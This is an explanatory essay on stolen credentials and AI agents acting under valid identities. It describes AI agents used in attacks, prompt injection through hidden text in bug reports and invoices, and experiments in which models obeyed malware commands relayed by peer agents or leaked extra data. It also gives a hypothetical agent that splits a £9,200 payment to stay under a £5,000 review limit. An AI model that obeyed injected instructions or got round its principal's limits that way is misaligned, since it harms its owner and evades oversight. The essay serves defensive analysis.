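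Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI agents plan and carry out security tests, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The agents then signed in as the applications whose secrets they had found and worked inside the organisations that used those applications.

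Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that Microsoft saw attackers signing in from a single internet address, starting on 28 October, with secrets that nobody had cancelled. In one case, the attackers took data from file storage and from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies keep passwords and keys, and misused the victim's Azure AI services. They also tried to steal login tokens from web applications. A compromised application can do whatever an administrator has allowed, so one that can read a key vault may give an attacker many more credentials.

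Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that an AI agent was pulling data from a key vault five minutes after it began searching GitHub. One batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one, without human help. The article also cites an FBI alert that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article, but the five-minute timeline comes from Microsoft.

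The AI agent didn't break any security check. The same secret would have worked for a person, and the article acknowledges that credentials have leaked for as long as public code has existed. The difference is that an AI agent leaves less time to respond. A company that replaced a leaked secret the next morning would be acting far faster than certificate authorities usually do, but still hours too late.

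### One vendor's secret, many customers

If the application belongs to a vendor, its secret may give access to many organisations' systems. In the podcast *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*, recorded on 14 October 2026, Fernando (2026) warns that most online software vendors connect to their customers' Microsoft systems through one application with one credential shared by all customers.

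The next day, attackers used such a credential to enter the systems of customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which copies companies' Microsoft 365 data. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that a backup service needs permission to read mailboxes, files and staff directories in order to copy them, and permission to write in order to restore them. Whoever holds the service's credential gets both permissions. ConnectWise kept the credential in its own Microsoft account, so the customers couldn't have leaked it.

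For a little over two hours on 15 October, the attackers requested tokens for one customer after another, a few seconds apart. As with Drift, they used a valid credential from an unusual location. The requests came from a commercial hosting provider, whereas the genuine application normally connected from addresses inside Microsoft's cloud.

Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) reports that in some cases the attackers made a second ConnectWise application give itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a Microsoft 365 system. They then added new secrets to other applications in the customers' systems, some valid until 2028. ConnectWise suspended the affected services and cancelled the shared credentials, but that didn't remove the new secrets, which each customer had to find and delete.

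Sources differ on how many customers the attackers reached. Huntress had confirmed 162 by the evening of 16 October, and Fernando gives a later Huntress count of 173. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave a much higher figure in November. Huntress mainly sees the organisations it protects, which may explain part of the gap.

The attackers also tried the credential on 16 organisations in fields such as national security, trade and critical minerals, but every attempt failed. Most of the 16 didn't use ConnectWise products, and the credential couldn't open a system that didn't have the application installed.

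Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940 and says that ARTEX accelerated it. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds its own records consistent with Microsoft's account and describes scripted tools that an operator steered. An AI agent may therefore have done much of the work, probably under an operator's direction.

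### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In all of these cases, a real identity service had issued the tokens. An attacker who steals the service's signing key can make tokens without the service.

In Lampson and colleagues' terms, the signing key speaks for every user of the service, as a certificate authority's key speaks for every publisher it certifies. Someone who steals the signing key doesn't need a victim's password, a second factor or an approved application.

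In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading other people's email using tokens it had signed with one of Microsoft's keys. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks. According to the review, investigators linked the group to China and believed its purpose was espionage. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

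Microsoft has separate sign-in systems for consumers and for organisations, each with its own keys. Storm-0558 had a consumer key from 2016, which should have worked only for services such as personal Outlook mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had published the public keys for both systems in one place, but it hadn't adequately updated the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart. Its email service for organisations therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. According to the review, the stolen key and this flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

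The key should have been out of use by then, as Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The system for organisations replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of which applications had opened mailboxes, looking for unusual access. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity in June 2023 could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Few of the other victims, if any, had the more expensive licence that included the log. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later recreated part of the attack and concluded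 that the intruders couldn't have avoided leaving entries in that log. When the Commerce Department learned it was a victim, Microsoft could turn the log on but couldn't supply earlier entries.

Microsoft first assumed that the attackers, Storm-0558, had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices, and took until 26 June to work out that the tokens were forgeries. British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because of Microsoft's early advice. After Microsoft withdrew the key, anyone still using it had to be one of the attackers, which helped Microsoft trace what they had done. The attackers switched to phishing almost immediately.

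Some victims told the FBI that they had mistaken Microsoft's notifications for spam. Congressman Bacon thought that a genuine email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a break in the underlying cryptography. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a system fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

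Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that the theft of the key is connected to an intrusion in 2021. Storm-0558 had compromised the laptop of an engineer at a company that Microsoft later bought, captured a login token, and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. If the two are connected, one stolen bearer token eventually led to the theft of a key that could forge many more.

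The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It argued that any of several measures would have stopped the attack or limited the damage. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would no longer have worked. If its email service had distinguished between the two kinds of key, the attackers would have reached consumer accounts but not the State Department. Microsoft could also have looked for tokens that its system would never have produced. The Board said other large cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. It learned about those controls partly from interviews with the providers, so the comparison may slightly favor them. Microsoft's own account supports most of the other criticisms.

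### Sign-on tokens forged after SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intruders had used a similar method in 2020 against individual organisations. Many companies run their own sign-on server. An employee logs in there once, and the server signs a statement, usually in a format called SAML, that cloud services such as Microsoft 365 accept in place of their own login. The statement names the employee and can record that they used a second factor.

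The intruders entered victims' networks through the backdoor in SolarWinds' update. In some networks, they gained administrator control, copied the sign-on server's private key, and used it to forge signed identity statements. They could then enter the victim's cloud email as any employee, and the forged statement could record a second factor that nobody had used. The security company CyberArk had described the technique in 2017 and named it Golden SAML.

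The cloud services worked as configured in this attack, trusting the organisation's sign-on server, so the intruders didn't need a flaw like the one in Microsoft's email service. Changing every employee's password would not have stopped them, because forged statements don't involve passwords. The organisation had to replace the signing key. Mandiant advised replacing it twice in quick succession, because Microsoft's sign-on server keeps the previous key valid for a while after the first replacement.

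When someone signs in with a forged statement, the cloud service logs the sign-in, but the organisation's server has no record of issuing the statement. An organisation that compares the two logs can find the forgery, provided it keeps both and the intruders haven't tampered with the server's log.

The table compares how far each kind of stolen credential reaches.

| What the thief has | What it opens | What the defender must do |
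|---|---|---|
| One user's or customer's token | The connected account, within the approved scope | Revoke the token |
| An application's secret | Every organisation that approved the application, within the permissions it granted | Replace the secret, then look for new ones that the thief added |
| An organisation's sign-on key | Any of its users, at every service that trusts its sign-on server | Replace the key and cancel existing sessions |
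| A cloud provider's signing key | Any user at any service that accepts tokens signed with the key | Withdraw the key everywhere and clear stored copies of tokens |

The number of victims in these cases doesn't follow the order of the table. Each Drift token opened one customer's systems, but Salesloft kept them all together, so one intruder put more than 700 organisations at risk. Storm-0558 could have read almost any organisation's Microsoft email but chose 22. Microsoft thinks the group was weighing what it wanted to learn against the chance of detection.

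Victims are also less likely to discover a theft themselves when the stolen credential is more powerful. Drift's customers could look for unfamiliar addresses in their own Salesforce logs, and ConnectWise's customers could check sign-ins by the backup application. When an attacker forges a token with a provider's key, customers may have no approved application to review and no stolen password to find. In the Storm-0558 case, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it began looking after a customer called.

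## Compromised AI agents acting under valid identities

Drift and the ConnectWise backup service were programs with fixed jobs, so a customer could predict their normal requests. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools and accounts, choose their own requests, based partly on whatever text they have just read. Companies still give agents the same kinds of credentials, and services check those credentials in the same way.

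### How agents get their authority

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses its owner's login. It may operate a browser where the owner is already signed in, or hold a copy of the owner's token. The service treats every request as the owner's, so its records can't show whether a person or a program sent it. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that agents often work this way and that it makes accountability difficult. Agents that control a screen are even harder to supervise, because they click the buttons a person would click and so bypass the programming interfaces where a service normally limits what an application can access.

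A company may instead give its agents a shared key. The service can then identify the company's account, but not which agent used the key or which employee asked for the work.

A delegated token names both the user who granted the authority and the agent that uses it. The service can give the agent a narrower scope than the user has and log the user and the agent separately. In 1992, Lampson and colleagues asked for similar records, which would show a user working through a particular machine.

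| How the agent gets in | What the service sees | What it can't see | What revocation cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's session | The owner | That an agent is involved | The owner's session as well |
| Shared key | The company that owns the key | Which agent is acting, and for whom | Every agent that uses the key |
| Delegated token | The user and the agent | Whether the user meant this particular action | That agent's access for that user |

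### What the newer schemes add

Delegated tokens are older than today's agents. An OAuth extension from 2020 has a field for an "actor" beside the field for the user. OpenID Connect for Agents, a proposal from 2025, would add fields for the model behind the agent, the company that supplies it and the chain of parties that passed the authority along. South wants services to stop accepting agents that pass as their users. Each agent would instead have to be distinguishable from its user and prove what that user delegated to it.

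Workload identity addresses the agent's half of the problem. The platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity and issues it a short-lived token or certificate on request, so the program has no password to store or leak. Examples include the OIDC tokens that GitHub issues to release workflows, Microsoft's managed identities for programs on its Azure cloud, and SPIFFE, an open standard under which running programs can get certificates.

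A certificate could also cover more than a name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that certifiers check and sign statements about an agent, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects and how much autonomy its owner has allowed. The certifier could revoke a statement that stopped being true. An agent ID would collect these statements for one instance (a running copy with its own user, memory and tools), because copies of the same model may behave differently and deserve different treatment.

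These schemes would fix a defect, since a service that can't tell an agent from its owner can't set different rules for them. But each field in a token is only as accurate as the issuer's information. A cloud platform can verify which program it started, but it has much less information about what that program will do after reading an email from a stranger.

According to South, OAuth works well when an agent operates inside one organisation while its user is present, but less well when the agent crosses organisations or keeps working after the user has left. No popular protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team, whose members may have different permissions.

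Harm done under an agent's valid identity can come from a thief using its credential, an outsider steering the agent, or the agent exceeding its instructions on its own. The credential check may look the same in all three cases.

### Theft of an agent's credentials

LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests from other software to many companies' language models. Its makers also run the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for managing AI agents. On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing the platform's master key ended up in one of the company's public GitHub repositories. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes the company's investigators, who found that staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys to revoke. But nobody revoked the master key, and on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker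 used it to enter the platform.

The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to the account that owned the company's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope, so it gave the attacker the owner's access to every repository. GitHub could not use the token to distinguish the agents' routine proposals from the attacker's commands, a problem with any agent that works through its owner's login.

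That evening the attacker ran jobs from throwaway branches, a method similar to that of the Red Hat attack, and collected the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. On 21 October the attacker overrode the branch protections and pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository under the name Berri-AI instead of BerriAI.

A LiteLLM release normally needs one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a device in the company's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule so that it could release more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The new rule was meant to involve two people, but GitHub could only check for two accounts, so the attacker was able to start the release with one engineer's token and approve it with another's.

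LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it about 27 minutes after it reached PyPI, and PyPI quarantined it 77 minutes later. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI development tools. On servers running LiteLLM, it could also look for the stored credentials LiteLLM uses to reach other companies' models.

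In November LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key and adopted keyless signing, in which the signer gets a short-lived certificate. This removes one secret that a thief could copy, but it probably would not have stopped the October release, because the company's real pipeline signed it.

Four weeks after the LiteLLM release, attackers targeted people who build agents with Microsoft's tools. On 17 November 2026, they published two malicious versions of agent-framework, a Microsoft package on PyPI with about 41,000 downloads a week. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a post by the security company Wiz, the first version appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected computer, even if no program there used the package.

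Much of the malware's search targeted workload identities. On Azure, a program gets its managed-identity token by requesting it from the platform, and the malware did the same for 12 services, including file storage, key vaults and Microsoft's AI services. The second version also requested OIDC tokens from GitHub workflows, which some organisations allow to be exchanged for access to Azure. Avoiding stored passwords did not protect against this, because the platform identifies the machine or job and issues tokens to any code running inside it. TanStack's attacker had exploited the same weakness.

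It is unclear how the attackers published under Microsoft's name. The project's repository had no matching release, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Genuine releases also come as two files alongside a companion package, whereas the first malicious version was a single file. Read takes this as a sign that someone may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI. Five days later, Microsoft still hadn't explained what happened, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

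The attackers limited how much they could collect by sending the stolen data to a free web service that captured at most 50 reports, but each report could contain several working credentials. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft advises affected users to rebuild their systems and replace any credentials the malware could have read.

### The confused deputy

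An outsider can also use an agent's authority without taking its credential. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about an incident roughly a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there recorded statistics about its own use, so the operating system let it write files in the compiler's home directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Customers could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

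Nobody had stolen a credential or impersonated anyone, and the operating system had correctly identified the compiler and looked up its permissions. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. He proposed making the customer pass along permission to write to a file together with the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no permission to pass along.

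Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. It puts an AI agent in the compiler's position. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker hides instructions in a comment inside a bug report or a proposed code change. A browser doesn't display the comment, so a maintainer viewing the page sees nothing wrong. The AI model reads the comment in the raw text and may use its tools differently as a result. Those tools run with the project's permissions, not the attacker's.

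Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an AI agent. A language model receives its owner's request and a stranger's document as one stream of text, and it can treat part of the document as part of the request. Correctly labeling the source of every sentence would not fully solve the problem, because an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount and account number from a document someone else wrote and then use its owner's authority to pay.

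An agent that serves a team can disclose restricted information even when nobody means harm. If a junior employee asks it to summarise a project and it reads a file that only the manager may open, the file's contents can end up in the summary. The file store allows this because it checks the agent's permission, which is valid, rather than the employee's.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The company's bank has issued a delegated token that names both the finance manager and the agent. The agent may pay up to £5,000 at a time and £20,000 a week. It signs each payment order with a private key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. Current proposals would not provide a much stronger identity than this.

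A timber merchant invoices the company for £3,840 every month. One month an outsider sends a copy of the usual invoice with a different account number. The outsider has hidden text in the file claiming that the merchant has changed banks and telling the agent not to compare the new details with the old ones. The agent follows the hidden text and orders the payment.

| Step | What the bank can verify | What the bank can't verify |
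|---|---|---|
| The manager authorises the agent | The manager logged in and approved the limits | Which payments the manager would refuse |
| The invoice arrives by email | Nothing, because the bank never receives it | Who wrote it |
| The agent reads the invoice and chooses an account | Nothing | Which words led to the choice |
| The agent sends the order | The token is valid, the agent's key signed the order, and nobody has altered it since | Why the agent signed it |
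| The bank applies the limits | £3,840 is under £5,000, and the week's total is under £20,000 | Whether the company owes anyone this money |
| The bank pays | The receiving account exists | Whether its owner is the timber merchant |

In this example, the agent signed the order with its own key, so the first two steps in the usual reasoning from a valid signature hold. The third step, from the agent's signature to the company's intent, fails because the company never meant to pay the outsider.

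If the outsider keeps sending poisoned invoices, the spending limit caps the company's losses at £20,000 a week, or £80,000 if nobody compares the payments with the accounts for four weeks. Among payments within the limit, it can't tell good from bad. The £3,840 looks ordinary because the outsider copied the figure from an ordinary invoice.

A forged account number could also fool a human clerk, and the bank would know no more than it does when an AI agent is fooled. But the clerk would be unlikely to mistake a sentence in a supplier's invoice for an order from her employer.

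The outsider's costs are also much lower than a thief's, because steering an agent takes c, the cost of getting the credential, out of the earlier calculation. Let q be the probability that the agent obeys a poisoned invoice and m the cost of sending one. As before, s is the share of verified items that the bank inspects, d is the chance that an inspection catches the fraud, and V is what a success is worth. On average, each invoice earns the outsider

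q·(1 − s·d)·V − m

If the agent obeys only one poisoned invoice in a hundred (q = 0.01), and the bank inspects 10% of verified payments and catches 95% of the frauds it inspects, each invoice earns the outsider an average of 0.01 × 0.905 × £3,840, or about £35, less the price of an email. If the bank inspected every payment, this would fall to about £1.92. These figures are invented, and they assume that failed attempts don't alert the company and that the outsider's account stays open. Still, an agent that resists 99 attempts out of 100 may be worth attacking when an attempt costs almost nothing.

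### Agents that exceed their instructions

Sometimes no outsider is involved. Suppose the finance manager tells the agent to pay every overdue invoice by Friday, and one is for £9,200. She set the £5,000 limit so that she would see large payments herself, but the agent pays the invoice in two halves of £4,600. Both orders carry valid signatures and fall within the limits, and the money goes to a supplier the company owes. The manager would have objected to splitting the payment, but the bank has no record of that.

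South traces this kind of gap to the way people instruct agents. Someone who clicks a button in an ordinary program leaves a clear record of what they wanted. An agent may instead get a loosely worded message, a photograph of an invoice or a long email thread, and it has to work out how much authority the instruction gives it. The token's scope limits what the agent may do, but within that limit the agent acts on its own interpretation.

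Narrowing an agent's scope is difficult because the user often can't predict which actions a flexible agent will need. A scope wide enough for every possibility gives the agent more authority than most tasks require. If the agent instead asks for each permission when it needs it, South expects people to face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex.

The bank's identity checks would pass a thief's order, the poisoned invoice and the split payment, because in all three cases the key is valid and the request is within its scope. The three cases need different responses, though. After a theft, the company should revoke the key and issue another. Replacing the key doesn't help when an agent has been reading poisoned invoices, because the same agent gets the new key and reads the next one. It doesn't stop an agent from splitting payments either, so the manager has to change the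 agent's instructions or limits.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools in one step of the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched the web for a developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. Binance noticed the malware, gave him a new computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They put him through several rounds of interviews with a fake company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, then gave him a coding test that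 contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they drained 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, then began draining bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the total.

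In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. He considers the rest familiar: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Security specialists had asked for years what attackers could do with AI models, but he thinks few had asked what attackers could do with the AI tools their victims already run.

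Segal's description fits the published facts. The thieves reached the signing service with stolen credentials and a script, as they might have done ten years earlier. But the AI tool helped them get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two people who worked on the wallets.

Neither Constantin nor Segal explains what the tool did. If it acted with the engineer's permissions, the attackers had stolen a user's session and the AI only made the attack easier. If it could reach colleagues' computers that he could not, it was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. In either case Binance would need to protect its engineers' sessions better, and in the second it would also need to restrict what the tool may do for each engineer.

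### Chains of agents

In the invoice example, one agent stands between the manager and the bank, but agents also pass work to other agents. Suppose the manager asks a planning agent to settle the month's bills. The planning agent hires a collecting agent from an outside firm to gather the invoices and list what is due. The collecting agent sends the list to a payment agent, which orders the payments.

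If every agent signs what it passes on, an investigator can follow the list back to the manager. Now suppose that nobody can verify the collecting agent. The payment agent's signature is as valid as before, but it proves only that the payment agent received a list and acted on it. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, with s for the instruction, the bank can confirm that

payer says (collector says (planner says s))

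The bank cannot confirm that the planner says s, because it has only the payer's word that the collector sent anything, and nobody can check the collector's word about the planner. Adding verified agents after the collector would not help, since each could vouch only for what it received. One unverifiable agent therefore weakens every later check in the chain.

That argument holds for whatever the unverifiable agent contributes, but not for everything in the chain. If the manager signs her original instruction and every agent passes it along unchanged, the payment agent can verify it directly, even if an unverifiable agent carried it. Users can verify a signed software package from an untrustworthy mirror for the same reason. But the manager can't sign the list of payees, because she doesn't know them yet. The harm from an unverifiable agent therefore depends on how much the others leave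 to its discretion.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South calls the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, was originally designed without authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth, along with a feature that lets any program register itself with a server and receive a credential. South considers this a critical flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The server can verify that such a credential is genuine, but not who is behind the program. The server also often has to log in to another service, such as GitHub or Salesforce. There is no settled method for this, so developers commonly build their own.

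Limits can also get lost when agents delegate work. If the payment agent splits its work among three helpers and gives each a copy of its £20,000 weekly limit, the helpers can together spend £60,000 without breaking a rule. To prevent this, the bank would have to count all their payments against the manager's original grant, so it would need to see the whole chain. South notes that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for narrowing authority at each step.

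Hidden instructions can also pass from one agent to another. If an invoice containing them steers the collecting agent, the outsider's instructions reach the payment agent in a message from a known agent, with a valid signature if the collecting agent signs its messages. Lateral phishing works similarly, using one person's compromised account to deceive their colleagues.

### The case for agent identity

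Chan and colleagues argue for agent identity largely because it gives people recourse after something goes wrong. AI agents are not legal persons, so nobody can sue or fine one. Identity binding, as the paper calls it, authenticates a person or company and links them to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to its driver. Someone the agent has harmed then knows whom to pursue. Chan and colleagues expect people to deal more readily with agents when they have that recourse, just as passengers get into strangers' cars more readily when a ride-sharing company has checked the driver's identity. The link could also serve as evidence that an agent made a contract on somebody's behalf.

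The identity of the person responsible for an agent need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal case, or the agent could prove only that some real person is responsible for it. Either approach answers one common objection to identifying agents, but an intermediary holding many people's identities would attract thieves.

The most immediate benefit of giving agents their own tokens is easier revocation. When LiteLLM's staff discovered the attack, they didn't yet know how the attacker had got engineers' tokens, so they removed all but one person from the company's GitHub organisation. If the agents had used their own delegated token, limited to proposing changes, the company could have cancelled it without removing its engineers. The stolen token would also have been much less useful to the attacker.

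Identity checks also keep out impostors, whose failed attempts don't appear in lists of successful attacks. In the invoice example, the bank refuses orders from anyone who lacks the agent's key. Without that check, an outsider could send the bank an order in the company's name, with no need for hidden text or a stolen key. Chan and colleagues also describe someone inventing thousands of identities to swamp an online vote. Tying each agent to a real person or company makes this much harder.

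Some of these benefits depend on wide adoption. An agent ID is useful only if the other party recognises it, whereas a tool that lets an owner interrupt or undo an agent's actions works even if nobody else has one. People can also break the link between an agent and its owner. Chan and colleagues point out that people can strip identifying data from a file and may be able to remove a watermark.

Attribution works best against owners who misuse their agents or supervise them badly, because the record leads to the party at fault, but when an outsider has steered the agent, it leads to the victim. The bank in the invoice example could truthfully show that the company's agent, acting under its finance manager's authority, had ordered the £3,840 payment. Chan and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think identity binding is useful even when the named party isn't fully responsible. But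 the company would have to clear itself with evidence that the bank never had, such as the poisoned invoice and the agent's own logs. Even that might not have been enough under the old Utah and Washington statutes, which held a key's owner responsible for whatever anyone did with it.

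## Experiments on whether AI agents defer to a trusted identity

In most of the cases so far, AI agents presented credentials that other systems checked. But agents also do the checking themselves when they decide whether to act on a request from their owner, a colleague's account or another agent. People and some antivirus products look less closely at a party they recognise, and several experiments bear on whether AI models do the same.

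### Impostors and compromised colleagues

Suppose the furniture maker's payment agent receives a message, apparently from the planning agent, telling it to pay a new supplier. If an impostor sent the message under the planning agent's name, the payment agent is deferring to a claimed identity, and a signature check would expose the fraud. But the planning agent may really have sent it, after reading a document in which an outsider had hidden instructions. The payment agent is then deferring to a genuine identity that an outsider is misusing. The signature check would pass, and it could make matters worse if the payment agent skipped some other check as a result.

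*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that obeyed an impostor who had merely copied the display name of the agent's owner. Anyone can type a display name, so it did not prove who the sender was. The agent would have avoided the mistake if it had required proof that the sender controlled the owner's account or key.

In one case in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), someone planted an attacker's address in the owner's profile, and the agent then treated that address as pre-approved. Checking the owner's identity more strictly would not have helped, because the owner and the profile were both real but the owner had not written that entry. Requiring the owner's signature on every change to the profile might have helped, unless the attacker could make the change from the owner's own account.

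An experiment could separate the effect of claiming a trusted identity from the effect of proving it by sending an agent the same harmful request from a stranger, under a trusted name without proof, and under a trusted name with proof the agent can check. The difference in compliance between the stranger and the unproven name would measure deference to a claim. Any further increase with proof would measure how much verification helps an attacker who controls a genuine identity. Each experiment below covers part of this comparison.

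### Commands passed on by another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware that would let an outsider control the machine. They delivered the installation command by three routes. In the direct route, they put it in the user's message. In the document route, they hid it in a file that the agent looked up while answering an ordinary question. In the peer route, one agent read the poisoned file and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the command line.

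The first and latest versions of this paper report different sets of success rates. The first covered 17 models and gave one result for each model and route. The latest covers 18 models, tries six wordings of the attack on each, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of them works. That change alone would raise the rates. The last column of the table comes from adding up the individual attempts in the latest version's detailed results.

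| Route | First version: models that obeyed | Latest version: models that obeyed at least once in six attempts | Latest version: share of all attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Peer | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

Only six of the 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested obeyed a peer agent more often than a direct message. Seven obeyed both equally often, and five obeyed the peer less often. They nevertheless conclude that models trust peer agents and will run commands for them that they refuse from anyone else. Some did. Llama 4 refused all six direct attempts and all six document attempts but obeyed a peer four times. Claude 4 Opus obeyed two direct attempts and five from a peer, and Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed one direct attempt and four from a peer.

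The routes also differed in more than the sender. In the direct and document routes, the command came with pressure, such as orders to run it at once without asking for confirmation, while the peer passed on the bare command. An order to skip confirmation is itself a warning sign, so a cautious model might refuse the direct version because of its wording and accept the peer's version because it looks routine. The researchers had also told the second agent that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. A cleaner test would have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions.

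The peer in this experiment really was the second agent's partner, but a poisoned file had steered it, much as hidden text in an invoice could steer the collecting agent in the earlier example. Proving its identity would have changed nothing, so the results are relevant to attacks that use a genuine identity. They can't show, however, how much of the obedience was due to the sender's identity. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them.

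### Turning trust up

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, directly varied the trust between two agents in conversation. One agent held sensitive information, and the other asked it for help with a task. In one example, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team for next quarter's budget. The agent holding the records should give only the total, but it may add names, salaries and home addresses.

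The researchers wrote 19 such scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, and ran 1,488 conversations. The agent holding the information had a trust score of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 towards the one requesting it. The main measure was the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which this agent revealed more than the task required.

The rate rose with trust for all four models when they ran under AgentScope, one of three software frameworks in the study. From the lowest trust score to the highest, it rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model, from 12% to 50% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 56% for Qwen, and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The rate also varied with the framework. For DeepSeek under AutoGen, it was already 38% at the lowest score and rose to 56% at the highest.

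To compare how strongly different systems react to trust, Xu and colleagues use a measure called authorization drift, the variance of the over-exposure rate across the three trust scores:

AD = [(e₁ − ē)² + (e₂ − ē)² + (e₃ − ē)²] / 3

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the rates at low, medium and high trust, and ē is their average. For DeepSeek under AgentScope, with rates of 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, drift is about 0.027. It was 0.078 for Llama-3-8B and 0.024 for GPT. Drift can be low even if a system leaks often. Of the three frameworks that ran DeepSeek, AutoGen had the highest over-exposure rate at every trust score but the lowest drift.

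Part of the rise in leaks is built into the experiment, because the trust score sets how strictly the agent screens what it discloses, how readily it refuses or asks for verification, and how much detail it adds. Raising the score loosens these rules. The more informative results are the differences between models given the same settings, and the leaks that happened even at the lowest score.

The paper also reports that trust makes agents better at their tasks, which would mean that making them safer would make them perform worse. The evidence for this is weak. The success rates the paper gives for Llama-3-8B, about 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, are identical to that model's over-exposure rates, and it cites the same chart for both. The samples are also small, since the 1,488 conversations are spread over the scenarios, trust scores, models and frameworks, with about four for each combination.

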